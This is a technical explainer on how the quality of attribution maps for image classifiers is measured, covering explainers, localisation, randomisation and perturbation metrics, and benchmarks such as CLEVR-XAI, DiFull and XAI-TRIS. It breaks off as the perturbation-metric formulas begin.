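# Measuring the quality of attribution maps, and whether tuning explanation methods to the metrics makes them better

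## What is an attribution map, and why is its quality hard to measure?

An attribution map gives each input of a machine-learning model a score for how much it contributed to one particular output. The inputs, also called features, can be pixels in an image, words in a text or columns in a table. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. An image classifier is a mathematical function that takes in an image and computes a number, the class score, for each possible class ("boat", "horse", "car"). It predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the function's parameters, often many millions of numbers, to fit labelled examples. The attribution scores for an image can be shown as a heatmap, with colours laid over the picture.

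An explainer is an algorithm that produces attribution maps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines its output for a network $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to a reference input $x'$ that represents the absence of signal, such as a black image. A map belongs to one input and one class, so a single photograph has one map for "boat" and another for "person". A score $a_i$ can be negative, which means that the feature counts against the class.

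The definition leaves open what "contribution" means, and explainers differ mainly in how they fill that gap.

### How the main explainers work

The simplest attribution method is *gradient saliency*, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers. It takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, $\partial S_c(x)/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. It has almost no settings apart from the choice between signed and absolute values. One known flaw is that it can miss inputs that affect the score. For example, the one-input function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, from Sundararajan and colleagues, rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit for the rise.

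*Integrated Gradients*, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the actual one and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input gets a score of 1, which is the whole change. The user chooses the reference input and the number of steps used to approximate the integral. According to the paper, 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

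*SmoothGrad* addresses a different complaint, that gradient maps look noisy. It adds random noise to $n$ copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps. The user sets the noise level and $n$.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) propagates the gradients of the class score back only as far as the last convolutional layer, then uses them to weight that layer's activations and produce a coarse map of important regions. Choosing a different layer produces a different map.

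LIME, SHAP and RISE query the network without needing access to its interior. *LIME* makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model (usually a linear one) to them. The coefficients of the simple model are the attribution. The user decides how many copies to make, how close they stay to the original, and how to cut an image into segments. *SHAP* uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Features are switched one at a time from their reference values to their actual values, and a feature's attribution is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders. With 10,000 pixels there are 10,000! orders, so in practice SHAP approximates this average, and the user has to choose the number of samples as well as the reference values. *RISE* hides random parts of the image under thousands of masks and averages the masks,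 weighting each by the class score the model gives the masked image. The user chooses the number of masks, their coarseness and the share of the image they hide. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used an earlier form of this idea, covering one portion of an image at a time and recording the classifier's output.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the class score at the output and passes it back layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ splits its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ below it in proportion to what each contributed to its activation, $z_{ij}$:

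$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

In this basic form, the pixel scores add up to the class score. There are many propagation rules for computing the shares. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a single rule throughout a neural network. The rule has two parameters, which they set to $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, and $\alpha$ controls the balance between evidence that excites a neuron and evidence that inhibits it. A user can also choose a different rule for each layer, so the number of possible LRP explainers for one network grows quickly with the number of layers.

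### Why there is no answer key

Attribution maps are hard to grade because no one can label the pixels of a photograph with their true contributions to a network's output. Those contributions are what the map is supposed to reveal. A classifier is easier to grade in principle, because someone can label a set of photographs and count how many the model gets right. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, a software toolkit for evaluating explainers, add that the field has no universally accepted definition of a correct explanation.

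The noise in gradient maps illustrates this difficulty. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, conceded that they could not tell in advance whether the scattered bright pixels were an artefact or a true picture of how the network classifies. If those pixels were central to the decision, smoothing them away would make the map prettier but less accurate. They suspected an artefact, and had some evidence that gradients fluctuate sharply between images no human could tell apart, but they had no ground truth to check this against.

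Attribution quality is hard to judge even for functions much simpler than a neural network. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a reference input of $(0, 0)$ and an actual input of $(1, 3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line between the two inputs and therefore sets the output. The Shapley method gives each input ½, because the output rises only once both inputs have been switched to their actual values, and each input is switched last in half of the possible orders. Both attributions are defensible, and they call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

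The same paper also constructs two small networks that return identical outputs for every input but receive different LRP maps because their internal arithmetic differs. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a defect. That seems right if the map is meant to describe how outputs depend on inputs, but much less obvious if it is meant to describe the network's computation.

When a map looks wrong, it is also hard to tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault. If a map for "boat" highlights something other than the boat, the explainer may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the model uses something else. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the explainer's errors from the model's errors or from side effects of altering the data. They turned instead to axioms, which are mathematical properties that any attribution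 ought to have. Axioms rule out some bad explainers, but as the $\min$ example shows, they single out a right answer only if one accepts enough of them.

### The boat and the water

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a real case of this in a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model that summarises small local patterns and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. They trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs in 20 classes. It did well on boats, with an average precision of about 71%, compared with 77% for a deep neural network. But the LRP maps showed that its evidence for almost every boat photograph was the water in the lower part of the image. Sails that cut across the horizon received negative scores because they hid the water. When the classifier was given a picture of a shipwreck on land, its output showed strong evidence against "boat" and it predicted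 "aeroplane".

People tend to confuse the faithfulness of an explanation with its plausibility. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does on the input. *Plausibility* is how well it agrees with what a person expects the model to use. The water map is faithful but implausible. A map that outlined the hull would be plausible, but it would misrepresent this classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues for keeping the two properties separate, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

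*Usefulness* is whether someone does a task better with the map than without it, so it depends on the person and the task. A developer who sees the water map learns that the classifier will probably fail on a boat in a dry dock and can collect different photographs, but the map doesn't help someone who wants to find the boat. Testing usefulness requires human subjects. For example, the Grad-CAM researchers asked untrained users to tell a stronger network from a weaker one by their maps alone, when both had made the same predictions. Most evaluation skips this step. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, describe "functionally grounded" metrics, which a computer can calculate without human subjects, as the standard for a first technical inspection of explainers.

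The shipwreck is decent evidence that the water map is faithful. There is stronger evidence for the same classifier's horse maps, which pointed to a copyright watermark in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs turned out to contain this watermark. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse. This is about as good as confirmation gets, and the test worked because a watermark is small, separate from everything else and easy to erase. The sea around a boat has none of these properties, and neither do most of the cues that networks use.

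### Families of metrics

Researchers have therefore built metrics that stand in for the missing answer key. They fall into a handful of families:

- Localisation metrics score how far the map falls inside a ground-truth mask, a region that someone declared in advance to be the right place, usually the outline of the object.
- Perturbation metrics remove features, or restore them, in the order the map gives, and track the model's output.
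- Robustness metrics measure how much the map changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays about the same.
- Complexity metrics measure how concise the map is, that is, whether a few features carry most of the score.
- Randomisation metrics scramble the model's parameters or the class labels and check that the map changes too, as it should if it depends on them.

Hedström and colleagues add a sixth group for axioms. They counted 27 metrics in their toolkit, with nine in the group they label "faithfulness" and six in localisation. The faithfulness group includes pixel flipping and most of the other perturbation metrics. The label is common in the literature but a little unfortunate, because researchers dispute whether these metrics measure faithfulness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness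 until someone has solved the ground-truth problem for deep networks.

Different families of metrics can disagree. An explainer that highlights the centre of every picture, whatever the model, would produce perfectly robust maps that could be made as concise as one likes. It would probably also do passably on localisation, since photographers tend to centre their subjects. But it would fail randomisation metrics, because its maps don't depend on the model. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) observes that there is no consensus on which metric to use and that the metrics' aims partly contradict one another.

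### Two kinds of settings, and a tempting idea

Metrics and explainers both have settings, which are easy to confuse. An explainer setting, such as an LRP rule or SmoothGrad's noise level, changes the map. A metric setting, such as the colour that replaces a removed pixel, changes only the map's score. The term "baseline" adds to the confusion because papers use it both for the reference input of Integrated Gradients and for the replacement value in a perturbation metric, and both are often black.

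Some choices could belong to either the drawing of the map or the metric. Smilkov and colleagues discuss taking absolute values as a question of how to draw a map, while Quantus makes it a setting of the metric. Those sails with negative scores were evidence *against* "boat", but taking absolute values makes them important pixels inside the outline of the boat, so a localisation metric would give credit for them.

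Once a metric exists, an obvious next step is to run an explainer under many settings, score the maps and keep the settings that score best. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which proposes a new way to explain deep networks, does this. It fixes the metric settings (for perturbation, 112 pixels per step, replaced by the mean of the image). It then ranks explainer configurations on two localisation metrics and several versions of pixel flipping, and selects the configurations with the best average rank for each group. It computes the final scores on a different set of images from the one used for ranking.

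A good argument for tuning explainers to a metric is that people tune them anyway. Smilkov and colleagues recommended 10 to 20% noise for SmoothGrad after looking at example maps, and they compared methods partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This tests plausibility, and the water map would fail it. A metric is at least explicit, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement.

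Searching for the map, or the settings, that maximise a quality metric may not produce a better explanation. If the boat classifier's maps are scored against a mask drawn around the hull, the search will favour whichever settings move the attribution off the water, even if the classifier relies on the water.

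## How do localisation metrics work, and when does a good score mislead?

The ground-truth mask in a localisation metric can be a box that an annotator drew around an object, the object's exact outline, or a region that a researcher built into an artificial image. Once the attribution map exists, the score can be calculated from the map and the mask without running the model again. This means the metrics take little compute, but it also causes most of their problems.

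### Four ways to score a map

The simplest localisation metric is the *pointing game*, which uses only the highest-scoring pixel in a map. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) applied it to maps for classes that appear in a photograph. A map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies on an object of the class, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy for a class is hits divided by attempts, and the overall result is the mean over classes.

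Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, defined two scores that use more of the map. Suppose the mask $G$ contains $K$ pixels, and pixel $p$ has a non-negative score $R_p$. *Relevance rank accuracy* is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels, $P_K$, that lie inside the mask. *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of the total score that lies inside it:

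$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

*Intersection over union* (IoU) first turns the map into a region, by keeping the pixels $A_t$ that score at least some threshold $t$. It then divides the area that the region and the mask share by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(t) = \frac{|A_t \cap G|}{|A_t \cup G|}$$

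Here is a map of nine pixels, next to a mask that covers the centre, the pixel to its right and the pixel below it:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The highest score, 4, is inside the mask, so the map scores a hit in the pointing game. The mask has three pixels, and two of the top three scores (4, 3 and 2) are inside it, so rank accuracy is 2/3. The scores sum to 10 overall and to 6 inside the mask, so mass accuracy is 0.60. IoU depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 1, the region has four pixels, two of which are in the mask, and the region and mask together cover five pixels, so IoU is 0.40. IoU is 0.50 at a threshold of 2 and 0.33 at a threshold of 4.

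These numbers mean little unless they are compared with the score of an uninformative map. A map with the same value everywhere has a mass accuracy equal to the fraction of the image that the mask covers, here 0.33, and a random ranking has the same rank accuracy on average. Even an uninformative map therefore scores high when the object is large.

Now cube every score in the map. The total becomes 100, of which 72 lies inside the mask, so mass accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.72. The order of the pixels is the same, so rank accuracy and the pointing game don't change. IoU at a threshold of 30% of the highest score falls from 0.50 to 0.25, because the pixel on the right drops below the threshold. Cubing adds no information about the model, but it makes the map better on one metric and worse on another. (If the highest score had been outside the mask, mass accuracy would have fallen instead.)

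Nobody cubes maps to cheat, as far as I am aware of any published case, but ordinary processing steps can have a similar effect.

An attribution map for a colour image starts with three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, which evaluators have to combine into one. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them and reported the best for each explainer and metric. Summing the squares did best for mass accuracy, and taking the largest absolute value did best for rank accuracy. Squaring has a similar effect to cubing, but a weaker one, and would raise the mass accuracy of the small map above from 0.60 to 0.67.

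The pointing game also has settings. Zhang and colleagues extended every object by a margin of 15 pixels because one of the methods they compared produced maps only 7 pixels across on the shorter side. They also blurred the noisier maps slightly, which improved those maps' scores. Some maps have no single highest pixel. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) proposes an explainer whose maps contain only zeros and ones, so the researchers added up maps of several sizes and blurred the sum before applying the pointing game. LIME also produces ties for the highest pixel, because it gives one score to a whole segment of the image (a superpixel).

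Localisation metrics can also rank the same methods differently because they favour different shapes of map. Zhang and colleagues proposed Excitation Backprop, which passes a class's signal down through the network's positive weights only, and a contrastive version, which subtracts the map for "not this class". On the harder photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, with GoogleNet, the contrastive version scored 72.3% in the pointing game and the plain version 60.4%. Zhang and colleagues then used the maps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, and counted a box as wrong if its IoU with the annotators' box was below 0.5. The contrastive version was wrong 57.0% of the time and the plain version 38.7%. They attribute this to the contrastive map usually marking only the most distinctive part of an object, while the box test favours maps that cover all of it. A classifier may well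 need only the distinctive part, so the box test can give a poor score to a map that correctly shows what the classifier used.

### How much the threshold matters

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured what the choice of threshold does to a comparison of explainers. She fine-tuned a network to separate melanomas from other skin lesions, and scored seven explainers on 500 test images against outlines of the lesions. She rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and computed IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. The mean scores at three of these thresholds were:

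| Explainer | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, where it overtakes XRAI, a method that adds up Integrated Gradients scores over image regions. LIME's own score is identical to four decimal places at all three thresholds, as it would be if its maps contained only two values. LIME moves up because the other maps shrink as the threshold rises, and the scores of the methods ahead of it fall.

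This is good evidence that a single threshold can decide a ranking, though the paper overstates the effect. According to its abstract, the threshold can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points", but that figure compares plain Integrated Gradients' IoU at one threshold with its own score over all thresholds. The method ranks last at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so its rank doesn't change.

To avoid picking a single threshold, Aksoy uses the area under the curve of IoU against threshold, but the result still depends on how the scores are spread out. In the nine-pixel example, the area is 0.37 for the original map and 0.33 for the cubed one. The thresholds also span only 0.9, so a map with the same IoU at every threshold gets an area equal to 90% of that IoU. This accounts for the whole 10% drop that the paper reports for LIME.

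The ranking of the explainers can also change with the size of the object. On small lesions, Blur Integrated Gradients came second of seven with an area of 0.096. On large lesions its area was the same, but it came sixth because most of the others had improved. Grad-CAM, for example, rose from 0.046 to 0.171. These results all come from one network and one collection of skin images, so the order may not carry over to other data.

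### What a hand-drawn box tests

These metrics can be no more reliable than the masks they use. A hand-drawn box marks what a person expects the model to use, so agreement with it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A faithful map of the boat classifier that relied on water would have scored poorly, because it would have highlighted water outside the box around the boat.

That classifier was an old design, but newer networks behave similarly. Arras and colleagues cite image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labels a green hillside as a herd of sheep when there are no sheep. Zhang and colleagues found the problem in their own results. Their method pointed to the tap when the target was a sink, and to the ski poles when the target was skis. They listed these as failures and suggested that the objects often appear together in the training photographs.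 If so, the network may have learned to recognise sinks by their taps, in which case the map was faithful even though the pointing game counted it as a miss. Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret a map in this way. Their map for the word "father" mostly highlighted the child, and they concluded that the network associates fathers with the presence of a child.

Photographers' habit of centring the subject can also produce high scores. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that always points at the centre, regardless of the photograph or the network. It scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, while LRP, applied to one of their three networks, scored 68.1%. A fixed blob in the middle of the picture would score fairly well on mass accuracy for the same reason.

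Pointing at the centre is less of an advantage when pictures are more crowded. On MS COCO, where many photographs contain several kinds of object, it succeeded 27.7% of the time, against 32.5% for LRP on the same network and 53.8% for the best combination of method and network. Scores on crowded pictures are more informative, and it helps to report the centre rule's score next to the others, though neither step solves the problem of the tap and the sink.

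### Maps that look right whatever the model has learned

A map can also fall on the object because the explainer traces shapes in the picture. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised the *model randomisation test* in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, computed the map again and measured how similar the two maps were. An explainer passes if its map changes a lot.

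They ran the test in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomised the layer nearest the output first, then each layer below it in turn, until no learned weights were left. In the other version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, the cascade had 17 steps. They compared maps by the rank order of their pixels, with and without the signs of the scores, and by two measures of visual similarity.

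Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, but Guided Backprop maps did not, even when the whole network was random. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each step back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed this test.

When the researchers ignored the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores, the maps stayed similar, and the bird in their example was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. This happens because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the method's formula lets the picture show through even when the gradient is noise. Taking absolute values, a common step before computing a localisation score, discards the signs, which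 are the part of the map that responded to the randomisation.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got over 95% of their training examples right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their Integrated Gradients maps for a handwritten zero still showed a zero. The researchers also compared several explainers' maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no model, and found them strikingly similar. An edge detector would do reasonably well on many localisation metrics because it marks the outline of whatever is in the picture.

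Researchers disagree about how much the test shows. Arras and colleagues, using a benchmark described below, found nearly the opposite, with Guided Backprop among the better explainers and Grad-CAM the worst. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the data. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed on tasks designed to control for this, so these results give no reason to prefer one over the other. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes an explainer's backward pass as a distribution over paths through the network, and finds that these distributions can differ clearly between a trained and a randomised network even when the final maps look alike. We can learn about the calculation from this difference, but someone who sees only the map still can't tell the two networks apart.

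A failed randomisation test is still a serious warning for the network and data tested, but a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, which could also be true of a bad map.

### Questions about rendered objects

Researchers have tried to repair localisation metrics by building masks that mark what the model must use to answer correctly. In CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, a network receives a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" and a computer-rendered scene of 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. The mask is the exact outline of the object that the question is about, so the same scene has a different mask for a different question. Highlighting the centre of the image or every edge doesn't help a map's score. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex ones.

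The design guarantees that the target object contains information about the answer and that the grey surface contains none. The pictures are also undamaged and of the kind the network was trained on, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives mean scores on the correctly answered simple questions. The last column uses a looser mask that covers every object in the scene.

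| Explainer | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Guided Backprop puts 0.72 of its score on objects and 0.58 on the right object. An edge detector couldn't single out the right object, because which object is right depends on the question. So, at least in this network, Guided Backprop maps reflect something the network has learned. Grad-CAM may score poorly because the network's convolutional layers process the picture before the question comes in. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions, which discards the information about which position the question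 made important. Its maps are also coarse, and its rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55 on objects of more than 1,000 pixels.

The benchmark still rests on the assumption that the network uses only the target object. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which require looking at the object itself, and the scores of the best explainers rose by no more than 0.02. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network may have to rule out the large cyan sphere next to it, and this network works by comparing pairs of positions. Integrated Gradients puts about a quarter of its score on objects other than the target, which could be an error or an accurate record of the comparison. The masks also leave out shadows, which the researchers concede the network could use to judge an object's shape.

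The region an attribution map should highlight is harder to define for complex questions. "How many objects are left of the grey cube?" involves the cube, the objects to its left and arguably everything else. Arras and colleagues made three masks for such questions, from strict to generous, and the mass accuracy of Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 across them.

The settings of an explainer mattered as much as the choice of explainer. Integrated Gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.27 with a black reference input, the usual choice, and 0.71 with a grey one. Part of this gain has nothing to do with the network. When both the surface and the reference are grey, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is close to zero, so the surface gets a score near zero whatever the network does with it. Arras and colleagues make the same point about Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's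 value. They say that centring the data would probably have improved its score. Searching for the explainer settings that maximise a localisation score will find effects of this kind. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the best settings on the same questions they used for the final scores. This probably inflates the scores of the explainers with the most settings to choose from.

### Grids of several images

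Another approach uses ordinary photographs and controls where they go. In the *grid pointing game*, which Moritz Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher joins photographs of different classes into an $n \times n$ grid and asks for the map of one class. The score is the share of the positive attribution that falls in the right cell. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, define it by a formula equivalent to

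$$\text{grid score} = \frac{\sum_{p \in C} \max(a_p, 0)}{\sum_{p} \max(a_p, 0)}$$

where $C$ is the set of pixels in the right cell, $a_p$ is the attribution at pixel $p$, and the lower sum runs over the whole grid. This is mass accuracy with a grid cell as the mask. A uniform map scores $1/n^2$, or 0.25 on a 2 × 2 grid. The mask takes in the whole photograph, so a classifier that recognises boats by the water no longer causes trouble, and nobody has to draw a box.

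The network processes the grid as one image, so any cell can affect the score for any class, and the grid can't guarantee that the evidence for a class lies only in its own cell. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog, where features of one dog raise the score for the other. A map that correctly marks both dogs loses points on the metric.

*DiFull* fixes the problem by changing the network so that each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier. The other photographs cannot affect its class score, so any attribution outside the right cell is certainly wrong. The test grids also include two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch explainers that mark everything resembling the class.

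Their experiments used 2 × 2 grids and two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. On the original grid game, gradient-based maps at the input pixels were barely better than uniform, and Grad-CAM did well. On DiFull, the gradient-based methods were almost perfect, but they cannot fail this test because a pixel with no connection to the output has a gradient of exactly zero. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, again because it averages gradients over positions, which fits with its failure on CLEVR-XAI. DiFull can expose a bad explainer, but it can't distinguish a good map from a poor one inside the right cell, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

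They also found that much of Grad-CAM's lead on the original game came from people applying it to a late layer. Integrated Gradients did about as well when they applied it to the same layer.

In a result relevant to tuning, Rao and colleagues blurred Integrated Gradients maps and scored them again on the grid game. On VGG11 the score rose steadily with the width of the blur. With a blur 257 pixels wide, on grids 448 pixels wide, pixel-level Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring needs no access to the model, so the gain could be an artefact. Rao and colleagues argue that a local sum can be a fair summary of noisy parts, because in networks of this type the individual pixel contributions add up to the class score. Blurring also gave Gradient × Input no systematic improvement on ResNet18, or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation (a step that rescales the values inside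 a network), which suggests that blurring alone doesn't produce high scores.

Rao and colleagues also tested a compromise, *DiPart*, which keeps some connections between neighbouring photographs, and its results were very similar to DiFull's. An extended version of the paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), presents both as stricter tests of faithfulness than the original game. *How to Probe* (2025) still uses the original game to evaluate explanations on ImageNet, alongside an "energy" version of the pointing game.

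### Planted features

A researcher can also control which feature determines the label. If each picture contains a digit and a geometric shape, chosen independently, and the label depends only on the digit, then a network that labels new pictures better than chance must be using the digit. The copyright watermark on the horse photographs was an accidental example of a feature that predicts the label, whereas researchers building a benchmark plant one on purpose.

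*Revisiting Sanity Checks* describes tasks of this kind. The researchers trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit, then compared their maps with those of a random network on the same pictures. The trained networks' maps marked the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from the random network's. Arras and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark with drawings of flowers, in which the colour of the petals or the stem indicated the class and maps were scored by their IoU with that part of the flower.

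Planting a feature guarantees that the network uses it, but doesn't show which of its pixels the network uses. One stroke may be enough to tell a 1 from a 0, in which case a map that marks only that stroke is faithful but has a low IoU. Irrelevant shapes may also slightly affect the output, because training is imperfect. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* acknowledges that the correct map remains unknown in general.

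### Suppressor variables

Even complete control over the data leaves a question about what the mask should contain. A *suppressor variable* is an input that has no statistical association with the thing to be predicted but still helps to predict it. Suppose a pixel on an object has the value $x_1 = y + b$, where $y$ is the quantity of interest and $b$ is the brightness of the room, and a background pixel has the value $x_2 = b$. If $y$ and $b$ are independent, the background pixel reveals nothing about $y$. But the best model is

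$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

and it uses the background pixel to cancel out the lighting. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) gives background that captures the general lighting as an example of a suppressor in photographs.

With $y = 2$ and $b = 5$, the pixels are 7 and 5 and the output is 2. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives the object pixel 7 and the background pixel −5. If the mask contains only the object, mass accuracy is 7/12, or 0.58, using absolute values, and 1 if negative scores are discarded. In a darker room, with $b = -5$, the object pixel gets −3 and the background pixel gets 5, so discarding negative scores gives a mass accuracy of 0.

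Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have built benchmarks around this problem. The first, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), used artificial data and linear models. The later *XAI-TRIS* reports that the explainers tested there wrongly assigned significant importance to suppressors, and it extends the test to non-linear problems. Its images contain small Tetris-like shapes on backgrounds of white noise, correlated noise or ImageNet photographs, and the mask is the position of the shape.

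*EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform that includes these pictures, explains how the suppressors arise. In the simplest task, the network must tell a T from an L, each at a fixed place. Smoothing the noise correlates neighbouring pixels, so a pixel just outside the shape contains information about the noise on top of the shape, and a network can use it to subtract that noise. Explainers tended to mark such pixels, and their scores dropped.

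Here the researcher knows exactly which pixels have a statistical association with the label. Whether a good map should mark only those pixels is a matter of opinion. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that it should, because people use maps to learn about the world. A doctor who sees a suppressor highlighted may mistake it for a sign of the disease, but changing it would not help the patient. This is a good argument about usefulness, but the model $x_1 - x_2$ does depend on the background pixel, $x_2$. A map that gives that pixel no credit would get a perfect score on the benchmark, even though it misdescribes the model by the definition of faithfulness used so far.

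The same tension runs through the remedies. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose PatternLocal, which fits a simple linear model around one input, as LIME does, and converts its weights into a description of how the inputs vary with the output. For a linear model, the standard conversion multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the lighting example, this gives

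$$\begin{pmatrix} \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_b^2 & \sigma_b^2 \\ \sigma_b^2 & \sigma_b^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_y^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of $y$ and $b$. The background pixel's score becomes exactly zero. After an extensive search over settings, PatternLocal outperformed the other explainers on *XAI-TRIS* and marked fewer pixels outside the mask. It did so by bringing in facts about the data that are not part of the model. If someone set the background pixel to zero, the model's output would jump from 2 to 7, so a metric that removes features and watches the output would count as important the very pixel that PatternLocal leaves out.

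## How do perturbation metrics turn removed inputs into a score?

A perturbation metric tests a map by removing the features with the highest scores and measuring how the model's output changes, so it needs no mask. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015), which introduced LRP, used this approach because a mask would miss blank pixels that matter to the network's decision. The network read handwritten digits, and LRP gave high scores to some blank pixels as well as to ink. One example is the gap on the left of a 3, since strokes there would make it an 8. Filling in the highest-scoring blank pixels quickly lowered the network's score for "3" and turned the digit into an 8.

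### The procedure

Most perturbation metrics follow the same steps:

1. Compute the map and rank the features from highest score to lowest.
2. Run the model on the intact input and record its output for the class that the map explains.
3. Replace the next batch of features in the ranking with the replacement value.
4. Run the model on the altered input and record the output for the same class, even if the model now predicts a different one.
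5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no features are left, or until a fixed share of them is gone.
6. Summarise the recorded outputs in one number, usually their average or the area under the curve.

The formulas are easier to read with some notation. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $S$ any subset of them. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and all the others take the replacement value $x'$:

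$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

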